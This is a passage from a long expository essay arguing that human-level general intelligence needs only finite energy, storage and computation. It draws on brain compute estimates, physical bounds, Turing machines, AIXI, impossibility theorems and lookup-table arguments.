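A second method scales up to the whole brain from a part whose work artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does, but he takes it as weak evidence that the first range is not far too low.

A third method uses Landauer's limit, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. The brain's 20 watts can therefore power at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If every operation in an equivalent computation corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain, matching the brain requires at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method conclusive. One reason for doubt is that a machine that undoes its own steps, like Bennett's reversible computer, can take many more steps than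 it erases bits. Still, Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher than this method's upper bound.

Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He describes these as personal degrees of confidence on a question without scientific consensus, and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

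In 2020, when Carlsmith wrote, a single V100 graphics chip could do about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cost about $1 billion. Fugaku was above Carlsmith's plausible range, but it did not think like a person. Speed is only one requirement, and Carlsmith's figures also assume suitable software and enough memory to keep the processors busy, though far less than a giant lookup table would need. He reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes required to store its synaptic weights, so the program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

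### The Bekenstein bound applies to people too

Someone who thinks that AGI needs more storage than physics allows may cite the Bekenstein bound as the ceiling that no machine can break. But that bound applies to every region of space, including the inside of a skull. A brain of 1.5 kilograms, treated as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, can hold at most

I = 2π × 0.067 × 1.5 × (3.0 × 10^8) / (1.05 × 10^-34 × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

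If general intelligence needed more bits than that, people would not have it. The bound therefore counts against the claim that general intelligence needs infinite storage. This argument doesn't rely on neuroscience, so it would hold even if the estimates from synapses were wrong by a factor of a trillion.

It also implies that a brain has finitely many states that any measurement could tell apart, at most 2 to the power 2.6 × 10^42. The senses can likewise send it only finitely many distinguishable signals in any short interval. A system is a finite-state machine if it has finitely many states and inputs, and its present state and input determine the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A computer with enough memory and a source of random numbers can imitate any finite-state machine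 as closely as anyone likes, so human behavior need not involve any infinite quantity.

The finite-state argument shows that infinite memory isn't needed, but it doesn't rule out a requirement larger than the universe can supply. The brain is evidence against such a requirement. Like the row of switches, it needs no list of its possible states, and it runs on 20 watts.

### From a brain to a computer

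The brain is not artificial, so its example alone does not show that a computer could do the same work. In *Quantum theory, the Church–Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine, using finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so if this principle is right, a computer could do whatever a brain does.

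Deutsch pointed out that the principle fails for ordinary computers in classical physics, because positions and speeds vary continuously and a machine with discrete states cannot copy them exactly. He argued that the principle is compatible with quantum theory if the simulating machine is a universal quantum computer. An ordinary computer can match a quantum computer's calculations to any accuracy short of perfection, but it may take exponentially longer.

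Applying the principle to minds assumes that thinking is something the brain does, that quantum theory or some equally computable successor governs the brain, and that the machine has as much time and memory as the job requires. The last assumption matters most for the question of resources. A direct simulation of n quantum particles with two states each has to keep track of 2^n numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10^90, roughly the number of bits Lloyd allows for all the matter and radiation in the universe, and a brain has around 10^26 atoms. An exact atom-by-atom simulation of a brain is therefore hopeless on an ordinary computer. Carlsmith's figures are so much smaller because he assumes that most of the atomic detail makes no difference to how well a brain performs a task, just as a pocket calculator gets the right sum whatever its individual atoms are doing. Deutsch's principle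 does not support that assumption.

Genewein and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for ordinary computers, that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources. They call this a widely accepted conjecture and name one well-known dissenter, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose.

### Penrose and physics that no program can follow

Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding is not computation. He started from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Gödel showed how to construct such a statement for any given set of rules, and a mathematician who trusts the rules can see that it is true. Penrose argued that if a mathematician's own reasoning followed a fixed set of rules, the mathematician could see a truth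 that those rules could not prove. He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no program can simulate, and he suggested looking for it in the collapse of the wave function, the step at which a quantum system settles into one definite outcome.

Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it. Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, so a mathematician has to know that they are consistent to know that the statement is true. If human reasoning did follow rules, they would be enormously complicated, and nobody could write them all down or be sure that they never lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians also make mistakes, which is some evidence that whatever rules they follow are not consistent.

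The physics is also in doubt. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the brain's warm environment would destroy the relevant quantum states within about 10^-13 seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Penrose's collaborators disputed the assumptions behind this calculation and calculated longer times. Nobody has yet found any physical process that programs cannot simulate.

Even if Penrose is right, his conclusion would not show that general intelligence needs infinite energy or storage, because the brain would be using its non-computable process on the same 20 watts and inside the same skull. His conclusion would count against AGI on ordinary computers, but engineers could try to build devices that use that process.

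### Does an analog brain need infinite precision?

An objection from the theory of neural networks does involve infinite storage. A digital computer works with separate values such as 0 and 1, while many quantities in a brain, such as voltages and chemical concentrations, seem to vary smoothly. Writing down a smoothly varying quantity exactly takes infinitely many digits. If thinking depended on all of those digits, no digital machine with finite storage could copy it.

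The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed in the 1990s, partly with the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, how much computing power those digits could provide. They studied idealised networks in which each connection has a numerical weight. Such a network can compute exactly what an ordinary computer can if its weights are fractions, but it can solve problems that no program can if its weights may be any real numbers. For example, the digits of one weight could list, one after another, whether each possible program eventually stops. No program can produce that list, but the network could read it from the weight.

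Such a weight amounts to infinite storage inside a single connection, which the Bekenstein bound rules out for any finite region with finite energy. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that only a number of digits proportional to T can affect the result of a computation of T steps. A person's life contains finitely many steps, so finitely many digits would be enough.

Noise reduces the number much further. In the late 1990s Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen studied analog computations in which small random disturbances affect every step. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the noisy system can recognise no more patterns than a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. The disturbances scramble the distant digits before the system can use them.

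Brains are very noisy. A signal that arrives at a synapse often fails to release any transmitter, the chemical that carries the message across. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many signals a synapse would have to average to reach the precision they had measured. If each signal succeeds with probability p, the number is

n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²).

For p = 0.1, that is 1,306 signals, which would take nearly 22 minutes at one signal per second. A synapse that takes this long to settle on one of 26 strengths isn't using strengths precise to a thousand decimal places. The measurements cover only synaptic size, so some other quantity in the brain might be more precise, but it would be subject to the same thermal noise.

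Genewein and colleagues grant that analog computation could in principle be more energy-efficient than digital. If so, a weaker form of the objection holds: a digital system with a brain's abilities may need more power than the brain does, perhaps much more, but not an infinite amount.

### Culture and tools

A person raised without language, teachers or books would fail most of the tasks on which people want to test AGI, so it may seem unfair to credit everything an educated adult can do to 3.5 MWh of energy. Genewein and colleagues also note that what counts as "human level" changes, because tools and textbooks make people more capable.

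It is possible to enlarge the sum. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived. If each of their brains had run at 20 watts for a generous 40 years, all the thinking behind human culture would have taken

10^11 × 20 W × 1.3 × 10^9 s ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 joules,

or about four years of the world's present energy use. Counting whole bodies would raise that to about twenty years. Either total is finite, and a machine doesn't have to pay it again, because the books already exist and a machine can read them just as a student can.

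Including culture also extends the existence argument from individuals to groups. A group of 50,000 experts working for ten years is the kind of bar that Genewein and colleagues use for superintelligence. The experts' brains together use one megawatt, or 88 gigawatt-hours over the decade, about as much electricity as 8,000 American households use in a year. A machine that only matched this group would also need finite resources, even after adding the group's bodies, laboratories and computers. Superintelligence has to outperform the group reliably, and people provide no existence proof for that.

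### The cost of finding the design

The energy a brain runs on does not include the energy evolution used to arrive at its design, a process that took about four billion years and countless organisms. This is the most serious objection to using the brain to estimate the resources AGI would need, because anyone building AGI has to find a design as well as run it.

Plants and microbes capture about 10^14 watts of sunlight today. At that rate, life has used about 10^31 joules over four billion years, enough to meet the world's present energy demand for some twenty billion years. That amount is finite, and the Sun emits as much in about ten hours. But if repeating the whole history of life were the only way to find a general intelligence, no economy could supply the energy.

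There are good reasons to think the search for intelligence could take far less energy than evolution used. Most of that sunlight fed organisms without any nervous system. Evolution kept only changes that helped an animal to reproduce, whether or not they led towards intelligence, while engineers can aim at intelligence directly, keep partial successes and copy from the human brain. The inherited information is also small. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or roughly 780 megabytes, from which a fertilised cell and its surroundings produce a brain that can learn the rest. However, a short result can still take a very large search to find, just as a short password can take many guesses.

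Evolution's success also does not show that the search for intelligence was easy. Any intelligent beings that evolve will find that evolution succeeded on their planet, even if it failed on a trillion others. Crows and octopuses evolved the ability to solve puzzles separately from us, which suggests that some steps towards intelligence are not rare accidents. But neither animal does mathematics, so the last steps towards human intelligence may have been unlikely.

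Machine learning also requires a search, called training, which can take much more computation than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A person's own learning gives a more hopeful comparison. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, twenty years come to about 6 × 10^23 operations, which Fugaku could perform in 18 days. But a newborn, unlike an untrained network, starts with what evolution has already found. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, its training would need little computation by the standards of a large laboratory. If it had to redo even a millionth of evolution's work at evolution's energy efficiency, it would still use as much energy as the world consumes in 20,000 years.

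Finite resources are therefore enough for human-level general intelligence, and the amounts for one educated person are modest. Because the brain is not made of silicon and was not trained by present methods, it does not show whether silicon chips can provide the same abilities, or whether those methods can find a suitable program at a price anyone would pay.

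## Must a general intelligence be able to solve every problem?

A brain works with finite resources, but the mathematical theory of general intelligence assumes infinite ones. Its standard computer has an endless tape, and its ideal agent weighs infinitely many hypotheses before each move. Logicians have also proved that no machine, however large, can answer every question of certain kinds. If AGI had to match the theory's ideal computer and agent, it would need infinite storage, and the critics would be right. Whether AGI must match them depends on whether "general" means as broad as a person or able to do anything.

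### The endless tape

The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to define what people can work out by following fixed rules. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he compared a person calculating to a machine with a finite number of internal states. The machine has a tape, which he called "the analogue of paper", divided into squares that each hold one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square. Its state and the symbol determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing justified the finite number of states by the limits of human memory, and the tape stores whatever doesn't fit in that memory.

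A machine described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* adds two whole numbers with only four working states. It represents the number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 and 4, separated by a 0, take up ten squares of tape. The machine changes the 0 to a 1 and erases two of the other ones, leaving eight, which represent 7. It never leaves those ten squares. The same four states can add numbers in the millions if the tape is long enough.

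A Turing machine's tape has infinitely many squares by definition, but the machine starts with symbols on finitely many of them and reaches at most one new square per step, so at any moment it has used a finite amount of tape. The memory it uses has no fixed limit but is always finite. An engineer could build it with a short tape and attach more whenever the machine reached the end.

A Turing machine's endless tape means that no function counts as uncomputable merely because time or memory ran out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. A proof that no Turing machine can do something therefore applies to every real computer, but real computers may also lack the time or memory to do things that a Turing machine can.

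### Language models with and without paper

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, adds it to the text and repeats. Its context window is the most text it can process at once. A model with a fixed window has finitely many possible inputs, so by itself it is a finite-state machine, like the turnstile.

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) asked whether an external memory would remove this restriction. He connected Google's model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a store of named entries. In each cycle, simple text-matching code fetched a prompt from the store, filled in saved values and passed it to the model, whose reply changed the store and named the next prompt. He used this loop to simulate a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols, which can run any program. He therefore needed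 to check the model's replies to only a finite set of prompts, and correct replies to those were enough for any computation.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans et al., 2024) then removed the separate store and used the model's own output as memory. The model reads from the front of a text and writes at the end, so it later reads what it wrote.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the universal machine to 1,857 rules of this kind. Each rule reads two symbols at the front of the text and appends one at the end, except for 14 rules that append two, which lets the text grow. An automated search found a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 carried out all 1,857 rules correctly. Untrained networks with random weights could do it too, once the researchers had trained a code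 to translate the symbols into and out of the network, though the trained code accounts for part of that result. Still, universality appears to require only a simple machine, since a machine with 15 states has it and nobody calls that machine intelligent. These results therefore remove an objection to AGI but give little reason to expect it.

They also depend on what surrounds the model. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that many universality proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input. Such a proof describes a family of larger and larger models, while a company deploys one model of fixed size. For a fixed model, they show that the outcome depends on what the software does with text that no longer fits:

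- If it replaces old text with a summary, as coding assistants do in long sessions, the system is still a finite-state machine. It cannot reliably check whether two strings of any length are the same.
- If it reads from the front and appends one token at the end, the system has as much power as a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of the input.
- If it lets the model read and write an external memory freely, the system can do whatever a Turing machine can.

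Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a similar conclusion for arithmetic. They prove that no single transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with finite precision can do sums of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. On very long inputs its codes for position begin to repeat and some of its internal weights round to zero, so it confuses sums that have different answers. Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. In a model with L layers and an input of n tokens, changing one earlier token shifts the output scores by at most a constant times

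(ln n)^(L−1) / n,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows, although a single digit can change the answer to a sum. Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent built from finite-precision transformers, with a memory and simple tools, can carry out any computation.

Hardly anyone can multiply two 20-digit numbers in their head, and nobody can do it for numbers of every length, but a patient person with enough paper can multiply numbers of any length. A machine as general as a person with a notebook needs a finite processor and a memory that somebody can enlarge.

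### An ideal agent that no computer can run

A more serious infinity appears in the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which describes the best possible general agent. The theory begins with prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, proposed that a predictor should consider every program that could have produced the data so far. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^-ℓ, so each extra bit halves it. The total weight behind a string of data x is

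M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next symbol is a is M(xa)/M(x).

Suppose the data are 0101010101. The program "repeat 01 forever" might take 20 bits, while "print 01 five times, then only 1s" might take 32. The shorter program gets 2^12, or 4,096, times as much weight, so the predictor gives a high probability to 0 as the next bit. Solomonoff proved that this method learns quickly. If a process that takes K bits to describe generates a binary sequence, the expected squared errors of the predicted probabilities total at most (K ln 2)/2, however long the sequence is. For K = 1,000, the total is below 347.

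Marcus Hutter, who is now one of Genewein's co-authors, extended this predictor to an agent called AIXI around 2000. AIXI acts in an unknown environment, which answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Before every move it does the following:

1. It finds all programs that could be the environment, given everything that has happened so far.
2. It weights each of them by 2^-ℓ.
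3. It works through every possible course of future actions and responses up to some horizon, and calculates the weighted average of the total reward.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that an action that reveals useful information raises AIXI's expected future rewards, so it explores when exploring is worthwhile and stops when it has learned enough.

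Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. It doesn't win in every environment, but no other agent has a higher average under these weights. Genewein and colleagues concede that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for building useful systems in this one. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, since that determines how long each program is.

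No computer can run AIXI, because none can complete step 1. A program may match the first 900 symbols of the data and then run for a billion steps without printing anything. It may be about to print the right symbol, or it may run forever without printing another, and no general method can determine which. A computer can raise its estimate of M(x) towards the true value by trying more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how far below that value the estimate remains.

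This makes perfection unattainable but doesn't mean that a high score requires an infinite machine. Some agent scores within 0.005 of the maximum. Its expected rewards have a finite total, so it earns all but 0.005 of that total in its first H moves, for some finite H. If only finitely many observations are possible at each move, there are finitely many histories of H moves, and a finite table can list the agent's choice in each of them. A machine with that table scores within 0.01 of AIXI. The table might be far too large for the universe to hold, and the argument gives no way of finding it, but it is still finite, and a less wasteful method might need less storage.

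### Finite versions and what they cost

Several researchers have replaced AIXI's infinities with finite limits. The oldest technique they could draw on is a search method that Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, published in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives an ℓ-bit program a share 2^-ℓ of the computing time and checks every answer that comes out. If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks the answer in t steps, the search succeeds within about

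t × 2^ℓ steps.

The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best program for the job, apart from a constant factor. For a program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, that factor is about 10^301.

Hutter's own finite version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per move. It first searches for proofs that particular programs never overestimate their future reward. At each move, it then runs the programs that passed and follows the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within these limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. Not counting the proof search, which is also enormous, each move takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With l = 400 bits, enough for 50 characters of code, and a single step for each program, one move would take 2.6 × 10^120 steps, more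 than Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the universe.

AIXItl therefore proves that a finite machine can be general in a very strong sense, but also that this way of building one is hopeless. The factor 2^l comes from trying every combination of l bits. Genewein and colleagues expect brute-force versions of AIXI to need very rapidly increasing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. They add that scaling up brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly.

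In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues showed that a cleverer search can reduce the computation needed. Their agent, a Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI, replaces the set of all programs with a set of decision trees, each of which predicts the next bit from at most the last D bits. There are more than 2^(2^(D−1)) such trees. For D = 10 that is over 10^154, so no computer could go through them one at a time. But because the trees share branches, a technique from data compression can calculate the exact weighted average over all of them with about D + 1 updates per bit, or eleven when D = 10. For planning, the agent samples only some possible futures at random.

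Without being given the rules, the agent learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze. The tradeoff is that it is not universal, because it cannot learn a pattern that depends on anything more than D bits back. Nobody has scaled this design up to human-level ability, and Genewein and colleagues note that modern AI has not mainly come from AIXI theory. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be viewed as another approximation of universal prediction, but describe the arguments for extending it to superintelligence as neither complete nor conclusive. The 2011 agent at least illustrates why a huge number of possibilities doesn't imply a huge amount of computation.

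### What the impossibility theorems exclude

Arguments that AGI is impossible often cite three mathematical results, but each result, stated exactly, rules out something more demanding than human intelligence.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes any program p and uses H to predict whether p stops when given its own code. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong. Therefore no program can answer correctly for all programs and inputs. The proof still allows a program to answer correctly in a great many cases and output "unknown" in the rest.

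People can't solve the halting problem either. A few lines of code can test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Working out whether the code ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove since 1742.

A machine that could answer every question of this kind would have to store, in some form, the infinite list of answers that Siegelmann's idealised network could keep in a single weight. So if "general" means able to solve every problem, general intelligence does require infinite storage.

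Gödel's theorem, the starting point of Penrose's argument, shows that no machine can settle every question of arithmetic from one fixed, consistent set of axioms that a program can check. The machine could adopt new axioms, as mathematicians sometimes do, but the enlarged set would leave other statements undecided. The theorem limits human mathematicians in the same way unless Penrose is right that their insight is not computation.

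The no-free-lunch theorems for learning and search, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, imply that no learner beats any other when averaged over all possible patterns with equal weight. Suppose a learner has seen some examples labelled yes or no and must guess the labels of three more. There are eight ways to label those three. If all eight are equally likely, whatever the learner has seen, any set of guesses gets an average of 1.5 right, the same as tossing a coin.

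But nearly all possible patterns are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand tables of yes-and-no labels has a description even ten bits shorter than the table. A person would also predict labels no better than a coin toss in a world drawn at random from such tables. The actual world contains regularities that both people and machines can exploit. Solomonoff's weights favour simple patterns, so some learners can do better than others under that weighting. The theorems rule out a learner that is best in every possible world.

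To use any of these results against AGI, a critic has to show that human-level performance requires something the result proves impossible. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by whether they make human-level language uncomputable, computable but requiring too much computation, or impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. He finds that even the arguments he can state formally are far from proven, usually because cognitive science can't yet supply the definitions, or because a theorem about the worst case doesn't settle typical cases. On his analysis, many arguments that seem to be about uncomputability are actually about learning, and therefore about finite resources.

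### The Infinite Choice Barrier

A recent argument, the Infinite Choice Barrier, is meant to prove that AGI is uncomputable. Its proponent defines AGI as an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do, and considers a range of problems so open-ended that no program can list them. The supposed theorem is that, for every program and every margin of error, this range contains a problem on which the program misses the best answer by at least that margin. If it holds, more energy or memory would make no difference. The proponent expects such failures where general intelligence matters most, in scientific revolutions, business decisions and moral dilemmas.

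Any program that always answers yes or no provably gets at least one question wrong. Suppose it is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?" Yes is wrong because the program didn't answer no, and no is wrong because it did. Upgrading the program produces a new program, which has its own question that it can't answer correctly. But a person who must answer yes or no faces the same problem, and failing one trick question doesn't make the person or the program incompetent.

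The theorem as stated is stronger, and it is false, because problems can be easy to solve even when no program can list exactly those problems. For example, if all programs are numbered, the problems could be the sums a + 0, one for each number a whose program never stops. No program can list exactly these sums, because such a list could be used to solve the halting problem. But a machine that has learned to add zero gets every one right.

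The published proof sketch relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program's behaviour has some given property. The theorem limits the testing of programs, not how good a program can be. No general test can determine whether arbitrary code sorts lists correctly, but correct sorting programs exist, and programmers have proved many of them correct one by one.

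A finite set of symbols can express new concepts because the symbols can be combined. This undermines another argument made alongside the theorem, that a machine with a finite set of symbols cannot form a concept outside the set, so a program trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. Einstein introduced relative time in ordinary German and familiar algebra, without any new letters. Whether today's training methods would lead a machine to such an idea is a fair question, but we can't answer it from the number of symbols the machine has.

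The other argument is that nobody can learn to predict some quantities, such as the returns on new ventures, because they vary so wildly that they have no finite average. Suppose the chance that an outcome exceeds x is 1/x, for every x from 1 upwards. The average is infinite, but the median is 2, which a forecaster can estimate well from a moderate number of cases. If a quantity really is impossible to predict, people can't predict it either.

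The proponent replies that people, unlike algorithms, sometimes step outside the terms of a problem and make a decision instead of continuing to compute. He accepts that these decisions may be wrong. But a program can also stop at a deadline and give its best guess, as chess programs do in timed games. And if human decisions may be wrong, a theorem about flawless answers doesn't distinguish people from machines. That distinction would require human judgement to be uncomputable. Penrose made the same claim, and the proponent offers no new evidence for it.

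### The best program for a given machine

A definition of general ability can avoid requiring infinite resources by taking the machine's limits into account. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they look until they find one that is good enough. He called this satisficing, and argued that a theory of rational choice has to include the chooser's limits.

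Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this idea a precise form for AI in 1995. Take a particular machine M and a particular environment E, which includes deadlines. Let V(l, M, E) be the average result when program l runs on that machine in that environment. The program is bounded-optimal if no other program that fits on the machine does better:

l* = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E).

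AIXI chooses the best action regardless of how much computation that takes, while a bounded-optimal program takes the best actions that its machine can work out in time. At least one such program exists for every finite machine. If the machine has room for a one-megabyte program, there are about 2^8,000,000 candidates, and because that number is finite, at least one of them must score as high as any other. Programs that run forever don't affect this, because they miss their deadlines and score badly.

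Russell and Subramanian used the sorting of mail as an example. In a simplified version, with invented numbers, a machine needs one second to move each letter and may think for t seconds about the address, which it then reads correctly with probability 1 − e^-t. The number of letters it sorts correctly per hour is

3,600 × (1 − e^-t) / (1 + t).

If the machine computes for five seconds per letter, it is right 99 per cent of the time but sorts only about 600 letters correctly. The best computing time is 1.15 seconds, which gives an accuracy of 68 per cent and about 1,140 correctly sorted letters. With a processor ten times as fast, the best program computes for 0.26 seconds, reads 93 per cent of addresses correctly and sorts about 2,640 letters correctly. Ability rises with computing power, but the machine never needs an infinite amount.

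The same definition works for AGI. Let E be the range of tasks that a typical person can do, each with a realistic time limit. AGI is possible on machine M if

max V(l, M, E) ≥ V(a typical person, E), where the maximum is over all programs l that fit on M.

Every quantity in this inequality is finite, and it involves only questions that people can answer. The halting problem, Gödel's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems don't determine whether the inequality holds for a given computer.

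The inequality also doesn't provide a way to find the program. No one could try all 2^8,000,000 candidates, and Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal programs only for simple environments. But AGI doesn't require the best program for its machine. Any program that reaches the human score is good enough in Simon's sense. A critic can still argue that such a program would have to contain a ready answer for every situation, and so would not fit on any machine that people could build.

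## Must it store every answer or predict everything exactly?

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a lookup table that could pass for a person in the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Some people define intelligence as the ability the test measures, which is giving sensible replies to whatever anybody might type. Block meant the table as an objection to the test, because it would meet this definition without thinking at all.

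Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into the length of the test, say an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it searches for a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is over. The programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

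### The size of the table

Block needed only a machine that is logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. A critic who says that AGI must work like Block's machine has to ask how big it would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

(10^4)^31 = 10^124

possible inputs of 31 words, which take about twelve seconds to say. A table with an entry for each would exceed even Lloyd's larger estimate of the universe's storage, 10^120 bits.

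Nearly all of those inputs are gibberish, but leaving them out of the table only slows its growth. Suppose only 20 of the 10,000 words make sense at each point in a sentence. The table then reaches the same size at 96 words instead of 31, and 96 words take less than 40 seconds to say. For a one-hour conversation in which the judge does half the talking, the table would need more than 10^5,800 entries.

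The critics would be right that AGI is impossible if general intelligence required a complete table of answers, but people manage without one. They hold hour-long conversations with brains that store a few hundred terabytes at most, so they must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

### Addition without a table

A system can compute answers instead of storing them. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of 20-digit numbers has 10^40 entries and, at one bit per atomic nucleus, would fill an asteroid about 40 kilometres across. A program that adds the same numbers takes a few lines. It starts at the right, adds two digits and any carry, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest, and repeats these steps one place to the left.

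The program still needs a small table of single-digit sums, such as 7 + 8 = 15. With a larger table, it can look up more and calculate less. Ignoring carries, a table for single digits has 100 entries, and adding two 20-digit numbers takes 20 steps. A table for blocks of five digits has 10^10 entries and cuts the sum to four steps. Each step saved requires far more storage than the one before.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque used addition to answer John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which is related to Block's. Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a book of instructions, without understanding a word. He argued that he still wouldn't understand Chinese if he memorised the book. Levesque replied that this depends on the book, and he replaced the Chinese messages with lists of twenty ten-digit numbers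 to add up.

Levesque's Book A is a table with 10^200 entries. Someone who memorised it could produce the right totals without knowing how to add, but the book cannot exist. Book B fits into a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of digits and a procedure for working down each column and carrying, which takes 600 lookups in the small table for a full list. Levesque argues that anybody who memorised Book B would have learned to add, whether or not they knew it was called addition.

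A table that stored only some of the answers would almost always fail. If Book A held 10^20 entries, roughly the limit of what Levesque thought anyone could build at the time, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10^180. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, made a similar argument about the Turing test in 2007. A judge who may ask anything can choose from more possible conversations than the universe could store, so a machine that keeps giving sensible replies is almost certainly working them out rather than reading them from a table.

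This inference needs an open-ended test, because a system can do very well on a fixed list of questions by memorising the answers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems that developers had used to compare their models. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, presumably because the solutions were in their training data. A high score on such a test may therefore reflect stored answers more than skill.

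Levesque's argument also leaves open whether working out the answers amounts to understanding. Searle's supporters would say it doesn't. But the definition of AGI used here concerns what a system can do, so a machine that worked out the right replies without understanding them would still qualify as AGI.

### What a finite agent has to leave out

Most possible tables of answers are random, so nothing much shorter can replace them. Addition can be compressed because its answers follow a pattern. Human conversation can evidently be compressed too, since a brain holds everything a person needs to converse.

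A finite agent has to compress in order to learn as well as to save space, according to *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*. An agent learns what follows from a situation by meeting it more than once. If there are X possible observations, all equally likely, the chance that any of them occurs twice among T observations is about

1 − exp(−T² / 2X).

There are 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 dots. Somebody who saw ten of them per second, chosen at random, for 80 years would see 2.5 × 10^10, and the chance of even one exact repeat would be about 10^-2,990. Real scenes are not equally likely, but noise in the eye or the camera still makes an exact repeat very improbable. An agent that recorded raw pictures would find every moment new and would never learn anything. It has to treat many different pictures as the same thing, such as "a dog",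 so that dogs recur often enough for it to learn about them.

The paper also tries to derive compression from heat. It divides the power an agent can use by Landauer's limit and treats the result as the most complex change of mind the agent can make in a given time. This argument is weaker because heat at the Landauer limit would hardly force a brain to leave anything out. For a brain on 20 watts, the limit is about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, whereas estimates for the signals from one eye are around 10^7 bits per second. A brain has to leave things out because of the number of possible situations, and that would be true even if erasing a bit took no energy. The further conclusion that physics makes language and logic inevitable needs more support than either argument provides.

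Physics therefore rules out building AGI by memorising everything, but engineers don't use that method. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes. If it accepts 100,000 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has 10^500,000 possible inputs, so it cannot store a separate answer for each.

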